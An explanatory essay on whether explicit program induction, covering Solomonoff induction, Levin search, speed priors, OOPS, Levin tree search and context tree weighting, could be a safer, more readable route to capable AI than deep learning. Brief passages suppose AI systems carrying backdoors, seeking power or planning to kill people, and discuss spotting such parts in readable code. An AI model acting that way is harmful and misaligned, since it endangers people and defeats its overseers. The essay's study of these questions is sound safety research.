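# Could explicit program induction replace deep learning as a safer route to capable AI?

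## The proposal and the ideal behind it

Program induction is a kind of machine learning in which the learner searches for an explicit program that reproduces the observed data and predicts new data. It is the part of program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from examples or a specification, that works from data. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems, instead adjusts the numerical weights of a many-layered neural network until its outputs fit the training data. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have asked whether program induction could replace deep learning as a route to capable AI, and whether the result would be safer.

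The question arises because training produces networks that are hard to understand. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, consists of about 175 billion unlabeled numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on AI risk, complained in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nobody has any idea what goes on inside these "giant inscrutable matrices and tensors of floating-point numbers". He attributes part of the problem to "the current optimization paradigm", under which, he writes, no one knows how to put a particular inner property into a system or check that it is there. His wording implies that another kind of design was possible, but it is less clear what kind. Cole Wyeth, in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), admits to not knowing precisely which alternative Yudkowsky had in mind, and pictures a clean, short program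 whose comments explain its starting assumptions and decision rules.

### The claimed gains

Advocates of explicit programs claim three gains in safety. The first is that people can read a program. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021), a survey of the branch of program induction that learns rules in formal logic, says that humans read such rules easily because logic resembles natural language. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017), Evans and Grefenstette claim more cautiously that even a complex machine-generated logic program is easier to understand than a large array of floating-point numbers. Both remarks are motivation for research rather than measurements of what readers understood. In *Constructability*, a proposal to build AI systems out of ordinary code, Segerie and Gédéon argue that a reviewer could more easily spot a backdoor or a part that seeks power in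 plain code.

Wyeth points out that the procedures for training and running a transformer, the network design behind current language models, are not very complicated. The opaque part is what training produces, so any claim that program induction is more readable has to be about the learned program. Wyeth suspects that even a short algorithm for intelligence would look like noise once it had learned enough. Readability also has limits as a safety measure. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that discovering that a medium-strength system is planning to kill people would not tell anyone how to build a stronger system without such plans.

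Another claimed gain is control over inductive bias, which means everything that makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. In program induction, the designer chooses the language in which the learner writes programs and the rule by which it ranks them. Evans and Grefenstette explain that inductive logic programming favours a short, general program over many special-case rules that happen to cover the training examples. Because the designer writes this preference down, other people can inspect it and object to it.

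A final advantage is that a program has an exact meaning, so a mathematician or a proof-checking tool can try to prove that it never does a certain thing on any input. Testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Not every advocate asks for proof. Segerie and Gédéon ask only for transparency, and expect legible code to be "orders of magnitude easier" to create than a proof about it.

Explicit programs will make AI safer only if they can do the work that people want from it. Otherwise, developers will go on using networks. Segerie and Gédéon treat this as the crux of their proposal. They ask whether anyone could write a system in plain code, with at most a few small networks mixed in, that beats AlphaZero (DeepMind's program for Go and chess) or GPT-2, and they concede that the answer may be no.

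### One sequence, several programs

Suppose the learner sees the numbers 1, 2, 4 and has to predict the next one. Each program that might have produced these numbers is a hypothesis. Before seeing any data, the learner gives each hypothesis a weight, called its prior. A common choice is to halve the weight for every extra bit of program length. The lengths below are invented for illustration.

| Program | Next number | Length | Prior weight | Share after seeing 1, 2, 4 |
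|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 1 and keep doubling | 8 | 10 bits | 2^(−10) | 73% |
| Start at 1, add 1, then 2, then 3, and so on | 7 | 12 bits | 2^(−12) | 18% |
| Print 1, 2, 4 over and over | 1 | 13 bits | 2^(−13) | 9% |

All three programs fit the data perfectly, so the shares in the last column come entirely from the prior. The learner gives 8 the highest probability. If the next number is 7, that rules out the first and third programs, and the second gets all the weight, even though it started with a quarter of the top program's weight.

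The table could go on for ever. As Furman notes in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), infinitely many programs could have produced any given set of observations, so a learner must prefer some over others, usually the simpler ones. This preference, called an inductive bias, cannot be neutral. Sterkenburg restates the standard lesson of learning theory in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), that every learning algorithm has restrictive assumptions which let it succeed in some circumstances and make it fail in others. In the example, a language with a built-in command for repeating a list might make the third program the shortest, and the same three numbers would then lead to a different bet. Program induction offers a bias that its designer can state in advance.

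### Solomonoff's ideal

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff applied this way of weighing hypotheses to all possible programs, rather than just three. The resulting method, Solomonoff induction, is the ideal that advocates of program induction most often have in mind. It relies on a measure of simplicity.

Fix a universal machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x:

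K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x },

where l(p) is the length of program p in bits. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, illustrate the underlying intuition with a string of one hundred 1s. A fair coin produces that string with probability 2^(−100), about 10^(−30), which is exactly its probability of producing any other string of that length. Yet anyone who saw the string would suspect a simple process behind it, and a very short program does print it. A typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. Changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x, though how harmless that constant is remains in dispute.

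Solomonoff's mixture M gives every finite string x of observed bits a probability:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum includes only minimal programs, those that would stop producing x if they lost their final bits. Otherwise the same program would be counted repeatedly with useless bits on the end. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the formula from an assumption that seems opposed to a preference for simplicity, namely that all programs of some large length L are equally likely. Each then has probability 2^(−L). A program that needs only l(p) bits appears 2^(L − l(p)) times in this collection, because any string of L − l(p) further bits can follow it without changing what it does. Multiplying the number of copies by the probability of each gives 2^(−l(p)), which doesn't depend on L.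 Short programs get more weight because more of the long ones are copies of them. Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that U prints something beginning with x when coin flips supply its program.

The learner predicts that the bit after x will be 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), which is the total weight of the programs that print x and then 1, divided by the total weight of all programs that print x. This is the same calculation as in the table, but with every program included. The programs are deterministic, but the method works even if the world involves chance because, as Rathmanner and Hutter explain, every random process that a computer can describe is equivalent to some mixture of deterministic ones.

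The main theorem about M dates from 1978. Suppose that some computable probability distribution μ generates the bits, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes μ. At each step, take the difference between the probability that M gives to the next bit being 0 and the true probability, square it, and average over the sequences that μ might produce. Hutter and colleagues state the result for the sum of these errors over all steps, without end:

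total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ).

The proof starts from the fact that M contains μ as a component with a weight of roughly 2^(−K(μ)), so M(x) can never fall below that fraction of μ(x). Log loss penalizes a predictor by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On any sequence, M's total penalty therefore exceeds that of μ, the true distribution, by at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 in natural units. By a standard inequality, the squared error at each step is at most half the expected excess penalty at that step, which gives the 2 in the denominator. Rathmanner and Hutter's bound is twice as large because they add up the errors for both possible next bits.

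The theorem means that a learner using M would make only a finite total error, however long it ran, and the simpler the process behind the data, the smaller that total. If a program of 1,000 bits describes the process, the total is at most about 347. Each prediction that misses the true probability by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such misses in an infinite sequence is fewer than 35,000. The learner does not need to be told what sort of process it faces, as long as a computer could simulate it. But the theorem does not determine when the misses will come, and K(μ) might be enormous for a process as complicated as human society.

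### Why nobody can run it

M is uncomputable because calculating the sum exactly would require knowing whether each program will ever print x. No general procedure can decide this, a limit known as the halting problem. One can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer and adding each one's weight when it prints x, but one can never tell how far the total still is from M(x). Predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such totals. Sterkenburg points out that with a ratio, one cannot even be sure that the latest approximation is better than the one before.

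A cleverer formula would not help, because no computable method can learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg gives a compact version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for this. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a next bit to which it assigns a probability of no more than one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it.

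Solomonoff nevertheless thought that his theory could serve as a "gold standard" for practical systems. Sterkenburg doubts this, because M was admired for learning every computable pattern, and any approximation that can actually be run loses that property. On this view, it is more useful to accept that a working learner must have a restrictive bias and to think hard about which one it should have. That seems right, and it weakens the safety proposal less than one might expect, because one of the proposal's claimed benefits was that people would choose the bias deliberately.

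The best-known computable relative of Solomonoff's method is the minimum description length principle (MDL). It picks a single hypothesis H, the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data D encoded with its help. Consider 1,000 coin flips, 900 of them heads. The hypothesis of a fair coin takes almost no space to state but leaves 1,000 bits of data to encode. A hypothesis that lists every flip leaves nothing to encode and is itself 1,000 bits long. To say that the coin lands heads 90% of the time takes about 10 bits, and with that knowledge an efficient code needs about 469 bits for the flips, so this hypothesis wins with a total of 479. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, notes that one can regard MDL as a computable approximation to Solomonoff induction, but that the available coding methods limit its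 power and that it needs considerably more data.

### The contrast with deep learning

Deep learning is also a search through programs in a loose sense, and the *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, on the blog Cold Takes, introduces machine learning in general that way. But a hypothesis in deep learning is one setting of all the weights in a network whose layout the designers have fixed, while in program induction it is a text in a programming language. Because weights vary smoothly, gradient descent can repeatedly calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error on the training data, and adjust them all at once. This doesn't work on program text, where altering one symbol may change the output completely or stop the program from running, so the learner must try candidate programs or find a better way to guide the search. Deep learning produces an array of numbers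 that performs the task, whereas program induction produces code that a person can run by hand, edit or pass to a proof tool. Networks have an inductive bias as well, but researchers have to discover it by experiment. Sterkenburg discusses one such study, in which researchers set the weights of small networks at random and found a strong tendency towards simple functions.

### Three versions of the proposal

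Proposals to use explicit programs as a safer route to AI vary. The most ambitious is pure program search, which keeps a general-purpose language and a preference for short programs, and approximates Solomonoff induction as well as the available computers allow. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) recommends the mathematician Leonid Levin's method, which divides computing time among all candidate programs according to their prior probability. Pure program search requires the least from the designer, who need not know anything about the subject matter, but it also requires the largest search.

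Bayesian inference over restricted explicit models gives up universality. The designer specifies a limited class of models, such as sets of logical rules or diagrams of cause and effect, and gives each a prior weight, which is then updated using the data. If the true process is in the class and has prior weight w, a counterpart of Solomonoff's bound limits the total expected squared error to at most ½ ln(1/w). For a thousand equally weighted models, that is about 3.5, a hundredth of the figure for the 1,000-bit process above. The calculation is computable if the class is finite and a computer can evaluate each model. The guarantee no longer holds if the true process lies outside the class, so the method depends heavily on how well the designer understands the domain. When that understanding is good, the method may need little data. *Inductive logic programming at 30* reports that inductive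 logic programming systems can often learn a rule from a single example when given background knowledge in logical form.

Hybrid systems still use neural networks. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) surveys systems that learn programs by combining symbolic search with gradient-based optimisation. These programs often contain small neural components. In Segerie and Gédéon's proposal, a large language model writes the code, automatic tests and human reviewers check each change, and only the audited code goes into use. Hybrids have the best prospect of matching deep learning on capability because they use it, but they also replace less of it than the other versions of the proposal do. Segerie and Gédéon acknowledge that the only way to get a good enough coding model today is to train an opaque network whose safety nobody can guarantee. Their plan confines that network to the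 laboratory while it writes the readable code that will replace it.

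## Levin search and the cost of searching all programs

Because of the halting problem, a learner that tried candidate programs one at a time would eventually get stuck on one that never stops. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a way round this, which is to run all the programs at once and halve a program's share of the computing time for every extra bit of its length. Unlike Solomonoff induction, which adds up the predictions of all programs, Levin search stops at the first program that works, and a computer can run it, but it takes a long time.

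### The search, phase by phase

Levin search needs a quick way to check answers. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the task as inverting a function g, which means finding, for a given x, some y such that g(y) = x. Candidate programs may print anything, so the computer has to check every output. In program induction, it checks whether the output matches the observed data.

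The usual version proceeds in phases. In phase i, the computer runs every program of length l ≤ i bits for up to 2^(i−l) steps and checks what it prints. If nothing passes, phase i + 1 starts every program again with twice as much time. In phase 30, a 1-bit program gets about 537 million steps, a 20-bit program gets 1,024, and a 30-bit program gets one. The step limit also stops programs that would otherwise run forever.

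Suppose that a program p of length l(p) produces the right answer, and that running and checking it takes t(p) steps. It succeeds in the first phase for which 2^(i−l(p)) is at least t(p). That phase is l(p) + log₂ t(p), rounded up to a whole number, so 2^i is less than 2 · 2^l(p) · t(p). The next step is to count the work in a phase. If no program is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−l) for all programs add up to at most 1, and phase i therefore takes at most 2^i steps. All the phases up to and including phase i take less than twice that. Putting these together,

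total steps < 4 · 2^l(p) · t(p).

In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) count the steps when every bit string is a candidate. The 2^l candidates of each length l together use 2^i steps, and there are i different lengths, so the phase takes i · 2^i steps.

The phase in which the search succeeds corresponds to a measure of complexity that Levin introduced:

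Kt(x) = min over p of { l(p) + log₂ t(p, x) },

where t(p, x) is the time that p takes to print x. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but here each doubling of the running time counts as much as one more bit of program. Kt is computable, because Levin search itself will eventually reach the program that achieves the minimum.

For a 20-bit solution that runs for 1,000 steps, the search ends in phase 30 after about 2 × 10^9 steps, which takes two seconds on a computer that runs a billion steps per second. A 60-bit solution with the same running time takes about 2 × 10^21 steps, or 75,000 years on that computer. A machine a billion times faster would find the 60-bit solution in 39 minutes, but would need 82 million years for a 100-bit one. Even a 60-bit program is short. In a language with 73 equally likely instructions, such as the one that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber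 uses in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, each instruction takes 6.2 bits, so 60 bits can hold only nine instructions.

Researchers still search exhaustively in very small languages. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) enumerates all programs up to a set length in a language of five instructions. It records two weights for each output, one based only on program length and another, in Levin's style, that also counts running time. These weights provide an exact standard for judging language models' predictions. Even with only five instructions to choose from, there are about 10 million programs of length ten and 95 trillion of length twenty.

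Theorists nevertheless call Levin search optimal, in the sense that its slowdown does not depend on the size of the problem. If some program p solves every instance of size n in f(n) steps, Levin search also does so in f(n) steps times a constant factor, 4 · 2^l(p). The difficulty is that this constant can be enormous, and Schmidhuber quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite".

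The designer can also replace 2^(−l(p)) with any other prior P(p), and the search then takes roughly t(p)/P(p). If the prior gives a solution a one-in-a-million chance, finding it takes about a million times its own running time. The designer can therefore shorten the search by dividing time among programs more cleverly or by finding a prior that favours the solution.

### Hutter's algorithm

Hutter's algorithm takes the first approach. It starts from a program p* that specifies the function to compute, perhaps very slowly, and looks for faster programs that provably compute the same function. Three processes run side by side:

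- With 10% of the time, the first works through all possible proofs in order of length. Whenever a proof establishes that some program p is equivalent to p* and that its running time never exceeds a bound t_p, the pair goes on a list.
- With another 10%, the second calculates these time bounds for the input at hand and keeps track of the lowest.
- With the remaining 80%, the third runs the program that currently has the lowest bound, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until it finishes.

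Hutter proves that for any equivalent program p with a provable time bound, the total time on input x is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p.

The factor 2^l(p) no longer multiplies the running time, because only one promising program at a time gets a large share of the computing time. Given the schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about 2n³ operations, the algorithm would, for large enough matrices, take at most about five times as long as a faster method that needs about n^2.81 operations.

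The constants now contain the exponential search time. Before the algorithm can use p, it must find the proof about p by trying all shorter proofs. Hutter estimates c_p as 40 · 2^(L+1) times a term that grows as L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, the first part alone is nearly 10^303. The other constant, d_p, contains a factor of 2 raised to the combined length of the program and its time bound. Hutter concedes that these figures are "tremendous". Schmidhuber compares the result to a 100-metre race in which the last runner is only a constant slower than the winner.

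The theorem also requires a formal specification of the problem. Hutter states that it doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems, and much of what people want from AI is poorly specified.

### Speed priors

Levin search and Hutter's algorithm each return an answer to a problem. Someone who wants predictions can instead keep Solomonoff's weighted sum and make slow programs count for less. Schmidhuber proposed the first such speed prior in 2002. Filan and colleagues analyse it alongside a variant of their own,

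S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)) / t(p, x), summed over all programs p that print x.

A program that is ten bits longer than another but runs 1,024 times as fast gets the same weight. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's version is the same sum with 2^(−2l(p)) in place of 2^(−l(p)), so it penalises length more heavily.

The variant predicts well. If a deterministic program generates the data in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length), a predictor based on S_Kt makes a number of errors that grows only as the logarithm of that length. Solomonoff's predictor would make finitely many errors, so the loss in accuracy from making the predictor computable looks modest. For data with randomness in it, the S_Kt predictor's extra loss over n steps, compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities, grows at most as √(n log n). For Schmidhuber's original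 prior, Filan and colleagues prove only the logarithmic bound on deterministic data, and they suspect that the result for random data is false.

The best methods that Filan and colleagues found for computing these priors take time exponential in the length of the data for Schmidhuber's prior, and doubly exponential time for S_Kt. They also prove that neither prior can be computed in polynomial time, even approximately. The proof adapts Putnam's argument against computable universal predictors. If S_Kt could be computed in polynomial time, then so could a sequence that its predictor gets wrong at every step, but the predictor should make few errors on any sequence computable in polynomial time.

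One encouraging exception is that Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time to approximate when the data come from a polynomial-time program. But the bound in the proof contains a factor of 2^(2l(p)), where p is the program that generated the data and l(p) is its length in bits. If p is 60 bits long, that factor is about 10^36, which makes the bound worse than the time Levin search needs to find p.

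### Reusing earlier solutions

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, is designed to improve the prior instead. It works through a series of tasks and permanently stores each program that solves one. On the next task, it spends half of its search time on programs that begin with the latest successful program and the other half on fresh ones. Fresh programs can call or copy stored code. They can also contain instructions that change the probabilities of later instructions, so the start of a program can redirect the search for the rest of it.

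The main experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, over a billion for 30 disks. According to Schmidhuber, planning programs of the time, which searched through sequences of moves, tended to fail above 15 disks. The puzzle is well suited to searching among programs because a short recursive program solves it for any n.

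OOPS found that program only after solving easier tasks. When it started directly on the Towers of Hanoi, it got no further than three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then started it on 30 tasks that involved writing n 1s followed by n 2s, for n up to 30. It found a general recursive solution to these in about a third of a day. Within three more days it found a ten-instruction program for the Towers of Hanoi that solved every case up to 30 disks. The whole run took four days and tested 94 billion beginnings of programs.

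The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raise the probability of the instructions that made up the earlier solution, including those for defining and calling a procedure. The remaining seven solve the puzzle. The full program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^(−11), but without the first three instructions, the seven essential ones had a probability of only 4.5 × 10^(−14). Schmidhuber estimates that this cut the search time by a factor of about 1,000, from years to days.

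Schmidhuber also reports that he raised the probabilities of several useful instructions by hand before the search began. If he had removed all but the seven instructions that the solver needs, the solver's probability would have been about one in a million, and the system could have solved the ten-disk puzzle within an hour without any easier tasks. The choice of language therefore mattered more than what the system learned from those tasks. OOPS does not devise its own easier tasks for a hard one, and solving a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer than solving the final task alone. Schmidhuber estimates that even a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the limits of physics, could add a program of only about 200 bits in a minute if the program ran for 10^20 steps, and that programs of 300 bits would remain out of reach for centuries.

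### Levin tree search

Levin tree search, the descendant of Levin's method that researchers now use most successfully, searches a tree, typically of moves in a puzzle. A policy gives each possible move a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability π(n) of reaching position n, and d(n) is the number of moves needed to reach it. The search always examines the successors of the position with the lowest d(n)/π(n). This is Levin's rule, except that the number of moves replaces running time and the policy replaces the preference for short programs.

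Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, give a short proof that the search expands at most

1 + d(n*)/π(n*)

positions before it reaches a solution n*. Take all the positions that cost no more than n*. They form a tree, and each of them lies on the path to one of its end points, so their number is at most 1 plus the sum of the depths of the end points. The depth of an end point is its probability times its cost, and its cost is at most d(n*)/π(n*). Since the probabilities of the end points add up to at most 1, the bound follows.

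The bound therefore depends heavily on the policy. For a solution 20 moves deep with two choices at each move, the bound is about 21 million expansions if the policy treats the choices as equally likely. If the policy gives the right choice a probability of 90% each time, the bound falls to 165. At a depth of 100 moves, the bound is nearly 4 million with the same 90% policy, but 274 with a policy that gives the right choice a probability of 99%. Orseau and colleagues cite a result that, for any policy, there are sets of problems on which every search algorithm needs about as many expansions as the bound in the worst case, unless it has more information.

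The policy is usually a neural network, but Orseau and colleagues used context models instead. A context is a small pattern, such as the contents of a few squares near the player, and each has its own table of probabilities for the next move. To choose a move, the program multiplies the tables of all the contexts that apply and rescales the result. A context can therefore help by ruling out a move, even if it doesn't indicate which move is right. For these models, the bound on search time is a convex function of the parameters, so it has no local minima worse than the global minimum. Training can therefore find the best parameters for a given set of solved puzzles, which no one can guarantee for a neural network.

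They compared the two kinds of policy on three puzzles: Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes on to targets; The Witness, where the player separates colours; and a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles. Both policies learned from the same 50,000 problems for each puzzle and started with the same search budget.

| Puzzle | Policy | Solved | Average expansions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Context models | 100% | 2,132 | 0.12 s |
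| Sokoban | Neural network | 100% | 2,640 | 19.5 s |
| The Witness | Context models | 100% | 103 | 0.009 s |
| The Witness | Neural network | 100% | 520 | 3.2 s |
| 24-tile puzzle | Context models | 100% | 5,667 | 0.24 s |
| 24-tile puzzle | Neural network | 0.9% | 39,006 | 31.1 s |

The context models also solved scrambled Rubik's cubes with an average of 498 expansions, compared with about 600,000 for DeepCubeA, an earlier system built around a large neural network. This comparison is less direct because DeepCubeA is designed to find short solutions. Its solutions averaged 21.5 moves, while those of the context models averaged 81.7.

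These are good results for a method without neural networks, though the networks in the table date from 2021. The designers also supplied the contexts, using their knowledge that a puzzle takes place on a grid or that a cube consists of smaller cubes. The learned model is not exactly a readable program. For the Rubik's cube it may contain up to about 1.3 million numbers, but each has a definite meaning. It measures how strongly a particular arrangement of two small cubes favours a particular turn.

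Later work has concentrated on breaking long problems into parts. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, imagine a tree 100 levels deep with two branches at each point, in which 1,000 clues lie at level 50 and the solution lies beneath one of them. Levin tree search needs at least 2^99 visits in the worst case. Finding all the clues first and then searching below each takes about 1001 × 2^51, nearly 300 billion times fewer. Their algorithm, root-LTS, achieves similar savings by starting a new search at every position it visits and dividing the time among the searches according to weights. If Levin tree search takes T steps, root-LTS with q well-placed restarts takes about q times the q-th root of T in the best case, so four restarts would reduce a trillion steps to about 4,000.

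The 2024 paper left open where the weights should come from. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) derives them from a learned estimate of the distance to the goal, from clusters of closely connected positions, or from both. The strongest competing method came from *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025) and uses neural networks to propose intermediate goals. In 2025 that method had solved all 10,000 training levels of a hard version of the video game BoulderDash, while plain Levin tree search solved 16 of them in 16 hours. When Tuero and colleagues filled 30% of the level with irrelevant dirt, the subgoal method solved 11 levels in 278 hours of computing time, while root-LTS with the distance estimate solved 9,996 in just over 8 hours. On the Sokoban test problems, however, a classical search method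 needed fewer expansions than any version of root-LTS.

The policies and distance estimates in these newer systems are neural networks. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies Levin tree search to reasoning steps written by a language model, using the model's own probabilities as the policy. The network only guides the search, which matters for safety because a bad policy makes the search slower but cannot make a wrong answer pass an independent check. The policy can still affect which answer comes first when several would pass, and in program induction many programs usually fit the data.

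### How hard the problem is in theory

These methods still take exponential time in general. There may be a faster method that nobody has found, so complexity theorists have asked whether one can exist at all. Finding the shortest program that fits the data is uncomputable if the program can run for any length of time. But if the program must also run quickly, anyone can check a candidate against the data in reasonable time, which puts the problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

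Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proves that learning efficient programs is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for finding the shortest efficient program that fits the data would yield fast randomized algorithms for every problem in NP, which most researchers believe don't exist. The question had been open since about 1990, when Ko asked it and showed that a common type of proof, one that still works when every computer can consult the same extra source of answers, could not settle it. The result applies to any system that must output the shortest program, including a neural network that writes code, but not to a learner that may give a much longer answer or one in another form.

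A related problem is partial circuit minimisation, where a circuit is a program without loops. The problem starts with a table that gives a function's value for some inputs and leaves the rest blank, and the task is to find the size of the smallest circuit that agrees with the filled-in entries. This closely resembles learning a rule from examples. In *Constant Depth Formula and Partial Function Versions of MCSP are Hard* (2020), Rahul Ilango proved that this problem has no polynomial-time algorithm if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle about satisfying many small conditions at once, takes time exponential in the number of variables.

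In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) recounts in "The Exponential Time Refutation". Anthropic (October 2026) published another refutation in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT". Ilango's theorem is still valid, but because its premise is false, it gives no reason to think the problem is hard. The conclusion still has other support, because Hirahara's paper also proves that partial circuit minimisation is NP-hard without using the hypothesis.

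The refutation also does not by itself make program search faster. One can translate the question of whether some 60-bit program prints these data within 1,000 steps into 3-SAT, but the formula has to describe every step of the computation and so needs many thousands of variables. With that many variables, an algorithm whose running time grows less than exponentially in their number may still take longer than trying all the 60-bit programs.

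NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case, and the data a learner meets in practice might be much easier. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima prove that NP contains problems that are hard on average if and only if, for some sources of data, it is hard on average to estimate the minimum description length of a program, within a certain factor, when no program need fit the data exactly. A proof that this kind of program induction is hard on typical data would therefore show that P differs from NP, and a proof that it is always easy on average would undermine most modern cryptography.

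## Bayesian inference over restricted models and probabilistic programs

Levin search considers every program as a candidate, which makes it slow. A learner can instead rule out most programs in advance and average over the models that remain. The difficulty is finding a class of models rich enough to contain something close to the truth, yet regular enough for a computer to average over.

### Context tree weighting

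Context tree weighting, a data compression method from 1995, solves this problem exactly for one class of models. Each model is a suffix tree, which predicts the next bit of a sequence from the most recent bits, and the values of those bits determine how many it uses. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a tree that uses only the last bit if that bit is 1, but the last two if it is 0. The sequence 1110 ends in 10, so the tree gives a 30% probability that the next bit is 1.

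These probabilities come from counts. If a zeros and b ones have followed a certain ending so far, the estimated probability that a 1 comes next is

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1),

which starts at one half and moves towards the observed frequency.

A tree's prior weight depends on the length of a code for its shape. Starting at the root, the code has a 1 wherever the tree branches and a 0 wherever it stops. A branch that reaches the maximum depth D needs no symbol, because it has to stop there. With D = 3, the example tree has the code 10100 and therefore a prior weight of 2^(−5), or 1/32. The weights of all the trees add up to 1.

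There are far too many trees to average over one by one. *Context Tree Switching* (2011) counts 26 trees of depth at most 3, 677 of depth at most 4 and 458,330 of depth at most 5. At depth 96, which Veness and colleagues used for several tasks, the number of trees has about 10^28 digits.

A recursion avoids the enumeration. For each possible ending s, the computer stores how many zeros and ones have followed it. Let Q(s) be the probability that the counting rule gives to those bits. The computer then works from the longest endings back to the root:

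P(s) = ½ Q(s) + ½ P(0s) P(1s),

where 0s and 1s are the endings that reach one bit further back. At depth D, P(s) is simply Q(s). The formula works because a tree either stops at s, which gives the first term, or branches there. If it branches, any subtree on one side can go with any subtree on the other, and multiplying two sums gives the sum over all such pairs. The halves multiply out to the prior weights, so the value at the root is the exact weighted average over all trees.

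Suppose that D = 1 and that, after an initial 0, the learner sees 10101010. Only two trees are possible. One ignores the past, and the other uses the previous bit. Each has a prior weight of one half.

| Tree | Probability of the eight bits | Share afterwards | Probability that 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the past | 0.0011 | 1.4% | 50% |
| Uses the previous bit | 0.0748 | 98.6% | 90% |

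The mixture predicts a 1 with probability 89.4%. When the next bit arrives, only the D + 1 endings that match the recent past need new values. The computation per bit is therefore proportional to D, even though the number of trees grows doubly exponentially with D. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) states the same result, also exact, for alphabets of any size, and *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) develops other priors that keep the calculation exact.

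The loss from not knowing the right tree is small. If the three-ending tree above generated 3,000 bits, the bound in *Context Tree Switching* implies that the mixture's total log loss would be at most about 25 bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the tree and its probabilities.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness and colleagues used context trees to build MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent based on Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. AIXI predicts with a Solomonoff mixture over all programs that might be running its environment, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward up to some horizon. MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the programs with suffix trees. It encodes each observation and reward in bits and uses a separate context tree for each bit. The context for each prediction includes the agent's own recent actions.

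Checking every possible future takes time exponential in the horizon, so the agent samples futures using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, it tries actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried, and samples their consequences from the context trees. Once it leaves the part of the future it has already explored, it acts at random until the horizon. It then includes the total reward in the running average of every action along the way. After a number of simulations, such as 500, it takes the action with the highest average.

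MC-AIXI-CTW received no rules for any of its test problems, which included small mazes, noughts and crosses and a three-card form of poker. On the eight smaller problems it came close to optimal play, and it matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learners. Planning mattered in a problem where the agent sits in a chair, with gold behind one door and a tiger behind the other. It can hear the tiger only while seated, but must stand up before it can open a door. MC-AIXI-CTW averaged 3.97 points per move. A simpler planner, which used the same learned model but rated each action by simulating random moves after it, averaged −0.97.

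Learning took from 2,500 moves for a maze to 5 million for the poker game. The largest test was a version of Pacman with about 10^60 states, in which the agent could sense only nearby walls, food and ghosts. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

Veness and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. A suffix tree of depth 96 cannot express the rule "repeat whatever appeared 1,000 bits ago", which takes one line in an ordinary programming language. The tree also does not represent objects or positions, so the agent must learn separately about each pattern of bits that a ghost might produce. Context tree weighting is fast because of the same restriction, since its recursion works only if the model splits into independent branches.

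### Probabilistic programs

Probabilistic programming allows much richer models but usually gives up exact averaging. A probabilistic program makes random choices, so running it produces a possible world and the data an observer in that world would see. The modeller describes how the data might have arisen, and a general-purpose inference algorithm works backwards from the actual data to the likely random choices.

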